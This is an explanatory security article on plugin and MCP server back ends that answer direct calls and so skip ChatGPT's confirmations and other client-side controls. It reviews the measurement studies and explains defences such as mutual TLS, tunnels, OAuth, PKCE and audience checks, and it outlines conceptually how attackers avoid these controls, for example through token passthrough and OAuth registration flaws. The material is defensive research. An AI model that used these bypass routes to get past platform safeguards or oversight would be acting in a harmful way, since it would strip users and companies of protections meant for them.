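The constraint is still worth having. OpenAI presents it as a way to reduce accidental leaks and the effects of prompt injection, and it can do both in ChatGPT, but it does not apply to all of the company's email.

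### Separate controls for ChatGPT and Codex

The other assistant can come from the same company. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's controls for custom MCP connections don't directly govern Codex. This makes sense because Codex on an employee's computer is another client of the calendar server, with its own connection.

If an administrator turns off the calendar's write actions in ChatGPT, an employee might still be able to create events from Codex. The company would have to set a separate limit in Codex, for example by restricting which MCP servers employees can enable. The two products can share company accounts and roles, but that doesn't make a rule in one apply in the other.

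Even within ChatGPT, OpenAI's approval permissions apply to conversations but not to Workspace Agents, which have their own settings. An administrator who wants the same rule everywhere has to check each product that can call the plugin.

MCP makes it more common for clients to reach a back end without going through a particular platform, because it is designed to let one server work with many assistants. A calendar company can build one MCP server for ChatGPT, Claude and Codex, but each of them applies its own confirmations and restrictions.

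The same gap can appear behind the MCP server if that server passes requests on to another service. For example, an MCP server might limit how many files an assistant can fetch from a storage company. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns against "token passthrough", in which the server accepts a token without checking that it was issued for that server, then forwards it to the storage company. Because the client holds a token that the storage company accepts, it may be able to call the company directly and avoid the limit. The 2025 version lists rate limiting, request validation and traffic monitoring among the controls that token passthrough can defeat.

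### Websites behind a protective proxy

Website owners had this problem long before AI assistants. Many pay a security company to run a proxy, a server that receives visitors' requests, blocks malicious ones and forwards the rest to the website's own server, known as the origin. The proxy also absorbs denial-of-service attacks, which try to overwhelm a site with requests.

The owner often sets up the proxy by changing the address associated with the website's name, so that visitors who use the name reach the proxy. But the origin server still has its own numerical address, and a request sent to that address bypasses the proxy.

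In *Maneuvering Around Clouds*, Vissers, Van Goethem and colleagues (2015) measured how often outsiders could discover the address of a website's origin server. They searched 17,877 websites protected by five companies for eight kinds of leak. To confirm that a possible address belonged to the right server, they compared the page it returned with the page on the protected website. They checked 250 matches by hand and found no errors.

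71.5% of the websites exposed their origin. The figure ranged from 52.0% to 92.0% across the five security companies, although the highest is somewhat misleading because one customer with many unused domains accounted for much of it. The most common problem was a subdomain that led straight to the origin, such as one the owner used for transferring files. Some owners had also kept the same address after signing up for protection, so old records still revealed it. In 42% of cases, a website had more than one kind of leak, so fixing one would not have been enough.

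Hiding the address is only part of the solution. Vissers and colleagues recommend a firewall that accepts connections only from the proxy, so that knowing the address isn't enough to reach the website. They conclude that the vast majority of customers had not set one up, because such a firewall would have made the researchers' test fail.

These figures are more than ten years old, and no recent measurement is directly comparable. *Detecting and Measuring Security Implications of Entangled Domain Verification in CDN* (2024) examined only one cause, in which a security company reveals the origin's address when a customer leaves. It found exposed origins for 727 of 4,766 websites (15.25%). This lower figure doesn't show that the overall problem has shrunk, because the study didn't test for other causes and covered only companies with this flaw.

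*A Trustworthy Electronic Voting System for Australian Federal Elections* (2018) describes an online voting system used in a state election in Western Australia. The system had a protective proxy, but for several days after voting opened, its server also accepted connections that did not come from the proxy. An attacker who knew the server's address could have tried to overload it directly. The operators later blocked these connections.

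The website studies are mainly about keeping a site online, and most of the pages behind the proxy were public anyway. A calendar plugin's back end holds private data and can change it, so a direct path could let someone read or change that data as well as take the service offline. The 71.5% figure also doesn't measure how many plugins answer direct calls, which needs a separate study.

### Checks that run only in the client

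MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, lists a closely related mistake in its catalogue of common software weaknesses. In this weakness, *CWE-602*, a server relies on the client to carry out a check that is supposed to protect the server.

One of its examples is a program for changing a customer's address. The client first sends the server a command to verify the user's password. If that succeeds, the client sends a second command with the username and the new address. The server carries out the second command without checking that the password was verified, so an attacker can write a client that skips the password step and changes anyone's address.

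ChatGPT is also a client of the calendar back end, even though it runs on OpenAI's servers and users can't rewrite it. An outsider doesn't need to alter ChatGPT's checks if they can call the back end from a program that lacks them.

The weakness isn't limited to small or careless developers. MITRE cites a 2022 study that found 56 vulnerabilities in equipment from ten makers of industrial control systems, which are used in areas such as power and water supply. Several of the makers had placed authentication in the client.

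MITRE advises repeating every client-side security check on the server. It adds that checks in the client remain useful, partly because they can give users helpful feedback. Parameter constraints do this too, since ChatGPT can explain why it won't email an outside address and help the user change the request. Duplicate checks can also reveal an attack. If the email back end applied the same rule and received a request for an outside address, the request probably wouldn't have come through a correctly configured ChatGPT.

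Only the plugin's developer, or someone else who controls the back end, can add the missing check. This may be why OpenAI's security team, after acknowledging the problems that Yan and colleagues reported, said they were outside its scope to resolve. OpenAI can't repair another company's server, but it can test, before listing a plugin, whether the back end refuses unauthorised requests. Yan and colleagues recommended that OpenAI assess the security of all third-party interfaces.

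### When is a direct call harmless?

Some back ends are public interfaces that anyone may use, as Ren recognises. Others serve the developer's own website or phone app. For example, a calendar company's customers need to reach their calendars outside ChatGPT. Ren's tests started from the principle that no request should get a response from a plugin without going through ChatGPT, which is too strict as a general rule.

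A back end can also serve several products from the same platform. Yan and colleagues sent identical prompts to the interfaces of old ChatGPT plugins and to the customised versions of ChatGPT that had replaced them. The results were essentially the same apart from wording, which suggests that the developers had kept the same back ends running after the plugin store closed.

A direct call does harm only if it avoids a protection that the platform alone provided, and the harm depends on whom that protection was for. ChatGPT's confirmation prompt, for example, protects users from actions that the model chose wrongly. Someone who creates an event in the calendar company's own app has already decided to create it, so they lose nothing by not seeing the prompt. But if a thief with that user's token avoids the prompt, the user loses a chance to stop the action.

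The email rule is different because it protects the company, including from mistakes by its own staff, so it can matter even when the caller is an employee with a valid token. Rate limits mostly protect the developer. A weather forecast contains no secrets, but a developer who relied on ChatGPT to limit requests could still receive a large bill.

Sometimes people choose a direct path for good reasons. *Quantifying User Password Exposure to Third-Party CDNs* (2023) describes websites that use a separate domain to send private requests around their proxy, so that the company running the proxy can't read them. This reveals the origin's address, and the proxy can't filter malicious requests or absorb an attack on that path. Similarly, when a calendar user avoids ChatGPT, OpenAI never receives the meetings, but the calendar company's server has to do all of the checking itself.

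## How many plugin back ends answer direct calls?

At least 173 of the 1,038 plugins in ChatGPT's original store, about one in six, had a back end that returned data to a program outside OpenAI. Yan and colleagues counted them in the months before the store closed in April 2024. MCP servers now fill the role of those back ends, and researchers who scanned the public internet in 2026 found thousands that require no credential. Some developers want their back end to be open to everyone, so these counts don't measure security failures.

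### The original ChatGPT plugins

To call a back end directly, Yan and colleagues needed its address and list of operations, which they could find through the manifest. The store didn't display manifests, but it linked to each plugin's legal document. The researchers replaced everything after the domain name in that link with the standard manifest path and tried to open the result. They found 368 readable manifests this way. Most of the other attempts ended in a server error, and 104 led to an unrelated page.

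They then wrote requests to match each plugin's specification and sent them from three IP addresses at different times. If the manifest contained a token, they also tried adding it to the request. The results depended on what the manifest said about authentication:

| Authentication declared in the manifest | Back ends tested | Returned valid data | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 228 | 141 | 62% |
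| Some | 104 | 32 | 31% |
| Total | 332 | 173 | 52% |

Of the 32 back ends in the middle row, 24 returned data without any credential, although their manifests listed one as required. The other 8 returned data only when the request included the token from the manifest.

The paper's figure of 52.1% is therefore a share of the 332 plugins that the researchers tested. As a share of the whole store, 173 plugins is 16.7%. But that lower figure treats the 706 untested plugins as if they would all have refused, which nobody knows. The two extremes are far apart:

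lowest possible share = 173 ÷ 1,038 ≈ 17%

highest possible share = (173 + 706) ÷ 1,038 ≈ 85%

The true share was probably well inside this range, but it may not have been 52%, because the 332 plugins were the ones whose manifests the researchers could find, not a random sample. Developers who left a manifest on their main website may have differed from the rest in other ways.

The count of 173 could also be too low for the plugins tested. Of the 159 that returned nothing useful, 55 refused because the request lacked authorisation, 62 returned errors such as "access prohibited" or "not found", and 42 rejected the researchers for sending too many requests. A back end that limits request rates might still answer a slower caller. Some responses changed with the time and the IP address, so the same interface could return an error to one request and data to another.

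However, the 173 plugins may have had fewer than 173 separate back ends. Eighteen of them had a contact address at mixerbox.com, the domain of a company that made many ChatGPT plugins. Ren found that 17 MixerBox plugins, including a calculator and a calendar, led to the same manifest, which described a guide to free television, so the researchers may have tested one television guide 17 times. This could have happened because they looked for manifests through legal links, and plugins that share a company website would all lead to the same file. If all 17 were in the count, counting them as one would reduce the total to 157.

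### Ren's figures

Ren's thesis also reports 173 back ends that answered, though it starts from slightly different totals of 1,033 plugins and 373 manifests. It isn't an independent check on these results, because Ren co-wrote the paper by Yan and colleagues and the two works share most of their data.

The details are less consistent. One of Ren's tables has the same split as the paper, with 24 back ends that answered despite declaring authentication and 8 that answered with a token. Another has 27 and 5, so the sizes of these smaller categories are uncertain. The number of back ends that failed to answer varies between 159, 172 and 173, and the reasons listed under the total of 159 add up to 173. Depending on which figure is right, 50% to 52% of the tested back ends answered, so the main result doesn't change much.

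In Ren's breakdown by type of authentication, direct calls returned data from 141 of 239 back ends with no authentication, 27 of 70 with OAuth and 5 of 34 with a bearer token. Surprisingly, OAuth did worse than a simple shared token. Some of the OAuth plugins might have used it for personal accounts while leaving a general search open to anyone, which would be harmless. But the thesis describes the same 27 plugins as using OAuth in one place and a verification token in another, so this comparison is weak evidence about either method.

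Ren treats 98 back ends that declared no authentication but didn't return data as examples of strong protection, which is also doubtful. These back ends asked for no credential, so they had none to check. They may have been broken, or the requests may have contained mistakes. Some developers might have accepted only requests from OpenAI's IP addresses, but the results can't show how many did.

### Were the manifests supposed to be private?

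Both studies treat a readable manifest as a leak. According to Yan and colleagues, OpenAI specified which details developers had to show users and which they had to hide, including interface information and authentication settings. They recommend that only the platform be able to read the manifest.

OpenAI's setup instructions suggest that the plugin manifest file wasn't a secret. In *Can we have the plugin Manifest file at location like*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, hoolirashmi asked whether the file could sit deeper inside a website. According to documentation quoted in one reply, ChatGPT looked for the file at a fixed path and couldn't install the plugin without it. A later reply added that a deeper location would be too hard for people to guess. Web servers normally give a file at a public address to anyone who requests it, and the quoted documentation included no instruction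 to restrict access. OpenAI may have left the technical details out of the store because most users didn't need them.

Another possible explanation is that many of the manifests the researchers couldn't find were at a different address. A reply in the same thread suggested putting the plugin at an address such as plugin.example.com and the main website at example.com. If the legal document was on the main website, a search that started there could easily miss the manifest. This would weaken Ren's suggestion that unreachable manifests reflect better protection.

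A public manifest makes an attacker's work easier. It leads to a list of the back end's operations, and Yan and colleagues cite earlier research showing that someone could copy a manifest to create a fake plugin. But a back end that checks credentials properly isn't made unsafe by having a public address.

### Was the verification token a password?

The 8 back ends that accepted a token from the manifest raise a similar question. 솔웅 (2023), in *Chat GPT Plugin*, copied OpenAI's authentication documentation onto a Korean-language blog in April of that year. It describes two different strings for a plugin that uses a shared token. The developer gave OpenAI an access token, which OpenAI encrypted and sent with each call to the back end. The developer also put a "verification token" in the manifest:

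```json
"auth": {
  "type": "service_http",
  "authorization_type": "bearer",
  "verification_tokens": {
    "openai": "token generated by ChatGPT"
  }
}
```

The verification token works like a common method of proving control of a website. A service generates a string, the owner publishes it at an agreed address, and the service checks that it's there. Such a string doesn't need to be secret. This is an inference, because the copied documentation doesn't explain the token's purpose or specify whether to hide it, but it fits the instruction to put the token in a file at a public address.

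OpenAI's sample code supports the same reading. *OpenAI Chat Plugin 認証についてドキュメントを読んでみた*, a Japanese post about the documentation, reproduces the code that checks each request. That code compares the caller's token with a separate service key, not with the verification token. A back end built like the sample would have rejected the string that Yan and colleagues took from the manifest.

The developers of the 8 back ends had probably used one string for both purposes. The terminology made this mistake easy to make. In *Service level authentication*, one developer assumed that the token for the plugin's own interface belonged in the manifest, so that ChatGPT could connect. For those 8 plugins, the published token worked as a password, even if OpenAI never intended it to be one. For other plugins, a visible verification token doesn't show that anyone could access the back end.

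Direct calls to the 141 back ends that declared no authentication were a documented feature. OpenAI's documentation, as copied by 솔웅, recommended this option for an open interface because it "allows traffic from sources other than just OpenAI plugin requests". Some developers may still have chosen "none" for data that needed protection, but Yan and colleagues didn't sort the replies by sensitivity, so how many did so is unknown.

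The clearest failures are therefore the 32 back ends that returned data even though their manifests declared some authentication. They make up 31% of the tested back ends that declared authentication, but only 3% of the whole store.

### After the researchers told OpenAI

Yan and colleagues used the bug-reporting service Bugcrowd to send OpenAI their findings and steps for reproducing them. OpenAI replied that the problems were outside its scope and didn't say whether it had passed them on to the plugins' developers. The researchers hadn't contacted the developers directly because there were too many.

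On 9 April 2024 they repeated their requests, and 111 of the 173 back ends still returned data:

| Type of back end | First test | 9 April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Declared no authentication | 141 | 89 |
| Declared authentication but answered without it | 24 | 17 |
| Answered with the manifest's token | 8 | 5 |
| Total | 173 | 111 |

The researchers describe this as a partial resolution, and it may be. But 9 April was also the last day of the plugin store, and some developers had probably shut down servers they no longer needed. This test cannot distinguish a server that is switched off from one that has started rejecting direct calls.

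The researchers also searched for the old plugins among GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT, by comparing names and icons. They found that 417 of the 1,038 plugins were still available as GPTs, and outsiders could still call the back ends of 41 of those.

### Live MCP servers in 2026

MCP makes back ends easier to find. A client first sends a standard handshake message, and the server replies with its name and what it can do. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* explains that one program can scan any MCP server because they all understand the same handshake. For the old plugins, the researchers had to write different requests for each interface.

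Zhou and colleagues used this handshake for a census of remote MCP servers, published in May 2026. They found 28,715 possible servers through FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. They sent each one a handshake and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid MCP response. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found only one that wasn't an MCP server.

| Authentication | Servers | Share |
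|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The census is good evidence that thousands of MCP servers were open to strangers, but it is a less exact count of separate services because the researchers counted each combination of IP address and port as one server. When they later examined 1,118 of the OAuth servers, they set aside 387 as redundant, for example because one service was running in several places. If duplicates were equally common among the open servers, the number of separate open services would be about a third lower.

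They also set aside 32 of the 1,118 because those servers turned out to require no authentication, much like the 24 ChatGPT plugins that declared authentication but didn't enforce it. Some of the OAuth servers in the census may also advertise a sign-in system but answer people who haven't signed in, in which case they belong in the top row.

Conversely, a server might complete a handshake with anyone but protect its sensitive tools, because OpenAI lets plugin developers mark each tool as open or as requiring OAuth. A travel company could let strangers search for flights but require a sign-in to see bookings. A scan that doesn't try the individual tools can miss this difference.

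### A server without OAuth may still require a credential

Padilla (2026), an independent researcher, tested individual tools in *Exposed by Design*. Padilla collected possible server addresses from eleven sources, including code repositories, plugin directories and records of website certificates. Four scans in July 2026 confirmed 640 different MCP servers. Padilla ran a full security test on 414 of them and found that 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth.

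A server without OAuth can still require an API key or a fixed token, so this figure is not the rate of unauthenticated servers, although Padilla calls it that in the discussion. In the scan on 21 July, 106 of 464 servers (22.8%) offered tools that anyone could use without a credential. This share is closer to the rate of open back ends, but Padilla recorded it for only one of the four scans. Protection may be somewhat worse than 22.8% suggests, because some servers had predictable or even empty tokens.

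The 91.8% is also probably too high for MCP servers in general. Padilla left out servers that answered the handshake with an authentication error, as a well-protected server often would. The remaining servers had all accepted a handshake from an unauthenticated client, so it isn't surprising that few of them used OAuth.

Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) no longer responded as MCP servers three days later. The next scan found only 25 new ones, so the total fell to 296. Some of the missing servers may have been experiments, previews of unfinished software or programs on a developer's laptop. Others could have returned later at a different address, so a disappearance doesn't mean that the developer fixed anything.

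The servers with the most serious problems were less likely to disappear. Of the 41 that Padilla rated as critical, only 9 (22%) disappeared over the same three days. The group is small, but this suggests that short-lived experiments do not account for all of the danger.

### Other counts

Security companies have published several more counts, though most of the figures here come from news reports or summaries of them. In December 2025 the security company Bitsight reported about 1,000 MCP servers on the public internet with no authorisation controls, according to SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025). Techzine's *Rapid adoption of AI agents exposes structural weakness in MCP* mentions a scan that found 1,862 servers without authentication. TrendAI's *MCP Security* reports 492 with neither authentication nor encryption. The largest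 count is from Censys, a company that scans the internet, which reported 12,520 exposed servers that required no credentials to connect in May 2026, according to Backlist's *Censys found 12,520 exposed MCP servers* (2026).

| Source | Published | Servers counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiliconANGLE, on Bitsight | December 2025 | No authorisation controls | About 1,000 |
| Zhou and colleagues | May 2026 | No authentication | 3,233 of 7,973 |
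| Backlist, on Censys | May 2026 | No credentials needed to connect | 12,520 |
| Padilla | August 2026 | Tools usable without a credential | 106 of 464 |

Much of the apparent twelvefold growth in open servers over the first five months of 2026 could come from differences in how each group searched and what it counted as one server. The two counts from May differ by a factor of almost four.

ThreatCluster's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Exposed MCP Servers Threaten Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that Wiz, which sells cloud security software, found at least one exposed MCP server in one of every six cloud environments, and that 70% of the exposed servers returned their full list of tools to anonymous callers. The list can help an attacker choose a target, but an attacker who can see a tool's name may not be able to use the tool.

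A larger collection of servers doesn't necessarily give a better answer. *Agent Smith in Action* (November 2026) analyses 10,121 MCP servers with 90,200 tools for vulnerabilities, but it mainly covers flaws in the tools. Two companies can run the same code with different access rules, so finding out whether a server accepts direct calls from strangers requires contacting it while it is running.

### Why are so many open?

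The original MCP specification, from November 2024, didn't require authentication for remote servers, according to Zhou and colleagues. The protocol was designed mainly for programs on the user's own computer, which strangers can't normally reach. A revision in March 2025 made OAuth the standard method for servers that authenticate callers over the web, but authentication remained optional, as Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* notes.

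Padilla argues that the developer tools made this worse, because the easiest way to create a web-based server produced one without authentication. The databases Elasticsearch and Redis had a similar problem, as they originally accepted network connections without a password. This explanation seems more convincing than thousands of developers each deciding that security didn't matter, and it suggests that safer defaults would help more than telling developers to be careful.

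Some servers are open for good reasons. OpenAI tells developers that many plugin servers can work anonymously if they only provide information, but those that offer customer data or make changes should authenticate users. It also requires a published plugin's MCP server to be on a publicly accessible domain. A scan could therefore find a weather plugin's server unauthenticated even though it meets OpenAI's guidelines.

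### From an open server to actual harm

Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One was a company's customer management system, intended for internal use. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers, email addresses and home or business addresses. The researchers reported the problem to the company.

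This case shows that serious exposure happens, but we can't estimate how often because the researchers don't give their sample size. One bad case in a sample of 50 would suggest roughly 65 among the 3,233 open servers, while one in 500 would suggest about six. Even these estimates would be very rough, because they would rest on a single case.

An open server can also expose data from other services whose credentials it holds. Wiz describes such servers that accept anonymous callers. If the calendar company ran one, a stranger might read meetings without obtaining a token.

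Across the 640 servers, Padilla also counted 687 tools that appeared to run system commands and required no authentication. One server can offer several such tools, so this isn't a count of vulnerable servers. The count also relies on the tools' names and descriptions, and a tool called "run command" may work only inside a sandbox. If the tool isn't restricted, a stranger could use it to control the machine itself, which is much more serious than reading a few records.

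Finding an open server doesn't show whether anyone has abused it. Only its logs could show that, and the developer may not have kept any. But attackers are unlikely to overlook these servers for long. SANS, a security training organisation, has observed unknown scanners sending MCP handshakes across the internet and looking for configuration files and credentials.

Counting only open servers also leaves out servers that can be attacked even though they require authentication. Zhou and colleagues found at least one security flaw in each of the 119 OAuth servers they could test fully, so the other 59% of servers in the census aren't necessarily safe.

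### Why the 2024 and 2026 figures don't show a trend

Comparing the shares of open back ends in 2024 and 2026 is misleading, whichever 2024 figure is used. The share seems to have fallen to 40.55% if the 2024 figure is 52.1%, but to have risen if it is 16.7%, which is the share of the whole plugin store.

The 2024 study by Yan and colleagues started with plugins that OpenAI had accepted into its store and counted those that returned meaningful data. The 2026 census by Zhou and colleagues started with anything on the internet that responded like an MCP server, including demonstrations that assistant users may never have seen, and counted those without authentication. An abandoned test server could therefore add to the census figure but would never have been in the 2024 study. A plugin that required no credential but returned an error would count as open in the census, but would not be among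 the 173 in the earlier study.

Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Padilla separated the servers behind plugins listed for ChatGPT or Claude from the rest, so their results can't show what proportion of the plugins now offered to ChatGPT users would answer a direct call. To measure a trend, researchers would need to take the plugins listed on one platform and send the same kinds of requests to their back ends at different times. They would also need to record which back ends were meant to be public and which had gone offline.

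## How can a back end check who is calling and for whom?

Suppose the calendar company's back end receives a request to delete next Tuesday's meeting with the lawyer. Before the back end carries it out, the developer needs a way to answer four questions:

- Did ChatGPT send the request?
- Which user is it for?
- May that user delete this particular meeting?
- Did ChatGPT's own checks run, such as asking the user to confirm?

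A request that really comes from ChatGPT may be for a stranger, and a user with a valid login may ask for somebody else's meeting, so a back end needs to check the caller, the user, and what that user is allowed to access. The table shows what the common mechanisms can establish.

| Mechanism | Is the caller ChatGPT? | Which user? | May the user do this to this object? | Did ChatGPT's checks run? |
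|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address allowlist | Only that it uses OpenAI's network | No | No | No |
| Mutual TLS | Yes | No | No | No |
| Private tunnel | Yes, if the server has no other entrance | No | No | No |
| Shared token | Only if nobody has copied it | No | No | No |
| OAuth token for each user | No, because a thief could present it | Yes | Only as far as its scopes go | No |
| Scopes | No | No | They cover types of action, not particular objects | No |
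| Object-level check | No | No, it needs the user's identity first | Yes | No |

None of the mechanisms lets the back end confirm that ChatGPT's checks ran. Mutual TLS comes close, because a request with ChatGPT's certificate has at least gone through ChatGPT. But ChatGPT's checks depend on settings that the back end can't see. If the user chose "Allow all actions", ChatGPT may have deleted the meeting without showing a prompt.

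### Recognising ChatGPT by its address

The simplest way to recognise ChatGPT is by the IP address its requests come from. OpenAI publishes a list of its address ranges, and a developer can set a firewall to reject everything else. OpenAI once described this filtering in its documentation as the only reliable control, according to a quotation in the forum thread *How stable is ChatGPT’s published egress IP ranges for Apps?* The developer who started the thread complained that the list changed so often that allowlisting was pointless and broke the plugin.

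The list can also be incomplete. In the summer of 2026, msandersfresha (2026), in *[bug] unpublished IP addresses*, reported connections from seven addresses that weren't on it. Another developer then listed 11 ranges that appeared to belong to OpenAI. OpenAI's refreshed list of 8 July covered all of them, but a later reply in the thread called the ranges "best effort" and strongly recommended mutual TLS instead.

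Even an accurate IP allowlist would block scripts on other networks but let in other ChatGPT users. OpenAI's *IP egress ranges* gives the same list for plugins, connectors, GPT actions and shopping features, and warns that an address doesn't identify a user or workspace. A stranger could add the calendar server to their own ChatGPT account as a custom plugin, and the requests would come from an approved address.

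### Mutual TLS

TLS is the encryption behind web addresses that start with `https`. Normally only the server proves its identity, by presenting a certificate. With mutual TLS, the client presents one too.

ChatGPT presents a certificate that OpenAI manages. According to OpenAI, the developer should check that the certificate leads back to OpenAI's published certificate authority, is valid for identifying a client and contains the name `mtls.prod.connectors.openai.com`. The developer shouldn't require one exact certificate, because OpenAI may replace it. An attacker can't pass this check by copying the certificate, because using it requires a private key that OpenAI keeps.

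Mutual TLS provides much stronger evidence than an IP address, but it identifies only ChatGPT. The stranger who adds the calendar server to their own account would also get through. OpenAI therefore says that mutual TLS doesn't replace user authorisation.

Requiring ChatGPT's certificate also blocks every other client, so a calendar company that wants to serve Claude too needs another way to admit it. Some of OpenAI's own requests may also fail. In */.well-known/openai-apps-challenge call during app submission does not support mTLS*, a developer found that mutual TLS worked for normal plugin calls but blocked the request OpenAI uses to verify a plugin's domain. A reply suggested requiring the certificate only on the routes that handle MCP calls.

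### Private tunnels

A company can also take its server off the public internet. OpenAI's *Secure MCP Tunnel* describes a program that the company runs inside its network. It opens an outgoing connection to OpenAI, collects any waiting requests, passes them to the MCP server and sends back the replies, so the company doesn't have to open its firewall to incoming connections.

A tunnel is the best of these defences against direct calls from strangers, because the server has no public address. The company also chooses which OpenAI organisations and ChatGPT workspaces can use the tunnel. But a program inside the company's network may still reach the server directly, and a request through the tunnel could be on behalf of any employee with access to the plugin. OpenAI provides only the connection, so the company's own systems must still decide what each user and program is allowed to do.

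Plugins in OpenAI's public directory need a stable public address, so OpenAI doesn't allow them to use tunnels. If the server has to stay private, OpenAI suggests putting a public proxy in front of it. Unlike a tunnel, the proxy gives strangers an address to call, so either the proxy or the server has to check who is calling.

The older option of a fixed API key has mostly disappeared. GPT actions can use one, but ChatGPT can't present a custom API key to an MCP server. A developer therefore needs mutual TLS to identify ChatGPT and OAuth to identify the user.

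### Does MCP require authorisation?

No. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the version released on 28 July, makes authorisation optional.

The March 2025 revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), describes authorisation as optional, although Zhou and colleagues write that it introduced OAuth 2.1 as the "mandatory framework" for authentication over the web. They probably meant that a server should use OAuth 2.1 if it authenticates users at all.

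The specification says that web-based servers that support authorisation "should" follow its rules. In technical standards, "should" allows exceptions and "must" doesn't. Servers on the user's own computer are supposed to get their credentials from their local environment instead of following the OAuth rules. Once a web-based server adopts the rules, many of them are "must" requirements, including the checks on tokens.

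Zhou and colleagues found no authentication on 40.55% of servers, which does not in itself violate MCP. OpenAI has stricter guidance for plugins that hold customer data, and it expects an authenticated server to follow MCP's OAuth rules.

### Logging in to the calendar

A login under the July 2026 rules starts with a refusal. ChatGPT sends a request without a token, and the calendar server replies (the addresses in these examples are invented):

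```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="https://mcp.calendar.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
  scope="events:read"
```

The reply gives ChatGPT the address of a metadata file and the scope it needs. The rest of the login goes like this:

1. ChatGPT reads the file to find the calendar company's authorisation server, which signs users in and issues tokens. It records that server's official identifier.
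2. ChatGPT identifies itself to the authorisation server and gives a return address for the user's browser.
3. ChatGPT creates a random secret, called a verifier, and calculates a second value from it, called a challenge. It sends the user's browser to the sign-in page with the challenge and the address of the calendar server.
4. The user signs in and approves `events:read`. The authorisation server sends the browser back to ChatGPT's return address with a one-time code.
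5. If the reply includes the authorisation server's identifier, ChatGPT compares it with the one it recorded. It then exchanges the code and the verifier for an access token.
6. ChatGPT attaches the token to every request, and the calendar server checks it every time.

The comparison in step 5 protects against a mix-up between servers. ChatGPT deals with many authorisation servers, and a malicious one could try to trick it into handing over a code from an honest one. The Agentic AI Foundation highlights this check among the changes in the July version. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced that Claude products were adopting that version too.

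The scopes that a server names in its refusal affect what the token allows, because MCP clients should request those scopes. If the server names none, clients request all the scopes in its metadata file. A careful developer would ask only for `events:read` at first. If the user later wants to delete a meeting, the server can refuse with a 403 response that names `events:delete`, and ChatGPT can ask the user for the extra permission.

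### What PKCE protects

The verifier and the challenge belong to a method called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). The challenge is a hash of the verifier:

challenge = SHA-256(verifier)

SHA-256 is practically impossible to reverse, so someone who sees the challenge can't work out the verifier. The authorisation server stores the challenge with the code. When ChatGPT sends the verifier, the server repeats the calculation and issues a token only if the result matches the stored challenge.

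A malicious program that intercepts the code on its way back to the client can't exchange it for a token, because it doesn't have the verifier. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires clients to use PKCE and to stop the login if the authorisation server doesn't advertise support for it.

PKCE proves only that whoever redeems the code also started the login. If an attacker starts a login and tricks the user into finishing it, the attacker already has the verifier needed to redeem the code. Preventing this attack depends on where the authorisation server will send codes, and on what the user sees before approving.

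### How a client introduces itself

An authorisation server needs each client's return addresses. A platform and a plugin developer can agree on these in advance, but an MCP server may also receive requests from assistants its developer has never heard of.

Dynamic client registration lets a new client register itself by sending its name and return addresses to the authorisation server, which sends back a client ID. This is convenient, but a client can falsely register under the name "ChatGPT" unless the server has some way to check the name.

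Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) marks dynamic registration as deprecated and recommends Client ID Metadata Documents instead. The client ID is then a web address where the client publishes its details. For example, ChatGPT can use `https://chatgpt.com/oauth/client.json`. The authorisation server downloads the document, confirms that the ID inside matches the address, and accepts only the return addresses listed there. An impostor could copy ChatGPT's name into another document but couldn't publish that document on chatgpt.com.

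This method works less well for programs on the user's own computer. Their return address is often `localhost`, which means "this computer", and a malicious program on the same computer might be listening there. MCP therefore requires authorisation servers to clearly show the host name in the return address when they ask for approval, and recommends that they add a warning if the client uses only `localhost`.

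The move from dynamic registration to metadata documents will take time. According to its developer guide, OpenAI prefers metadata documents but still supports dynamic registration. In a June 2026 whitepaper, it recommended dynamic registration for custom plugins.

### A token for one server only

An access token should work at only one server, its audience. If the calendar token were in a common readable format, its contents might be:

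```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.calendar.example",
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "aud": "https://mcp.calendar.example",
  "scope": "events:read",
  "exp": 1796083200
}
```

The fields give the token's issuer, user, audience, permissions and expiry time. ChatGPT includes the calendar server's address in the login, and the authorisation server copies it into the token as the audience. MCP requires clients to send this address even if the authorisation server doesn't support the feature. It also requires MCP servers to reject tokens meant for another server.

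Suppose the calendar and travel companies use the same sign-in provider, and a user connects both plugins. The travel server receives a token signed by the provider. If the calendar server checks only the signature and expiry time, the travel company could present that token there and might be able to read the user's events. Isolation inside ChatGPT could not prevent this, because the request would not involve the model or the platform. The calendar server can prevent it by also checking `aud` and rejecting the token because it names the travel server.

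The audience rule also explains MCP's ban on token passthrough. If the calendar server forwarded ChatGPT's token to a video company that supplies meeting links, the video company could accept it only by skipping its own audience check. The video company could also use the token to read the user's events from the calendar server. MCP instead requires the calendar server to use a separate token issued by the video company's authorisation server. A leak at one company is then less likely to spread to the other.

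Audience checks don't stop a thief from using a calendar token at the calendar server itself. MCP's remedies are secure storage and tokens that expire quickly, so a stolen one soon stops working.

### Flaws in 119 real servers

The study by Zhou and colleagues shows how often developers get these logins wrong. The researchers connected Microsoft's Copilot in a code editor to live MCP servers and recorded the login traffic. Their software checked for missing protections and sent altered requests, such as one with an attacker's return address. The researchers confirmed each result by hand.

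All 119 servers had at least one flaw. The researchers report 325 flaws in total, but their counts for the nine types add up to 335.

| Flaw | What the server did wrong | Servers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious registration | Let anyone register a client with any return address | 114 (95.8%) |
| PKCE downgrade | Accepted a login without PKCE, or with a version that doesn't hash the verifier | 81 (68.1%) |
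| Consent page bypass | Didn't show the user the return address | 72 (60.5%) |
| Open redirect | Accepted a return address that didn't match the registered one | 28 (23.5%) |
| Blind client trust | Accepted a client ID that nobody had registered | 12 (10.1%) |
| Layer inconsistency | Used PKCE with the assistant but not with the service behind the MCP server | 12 (10.1%) |
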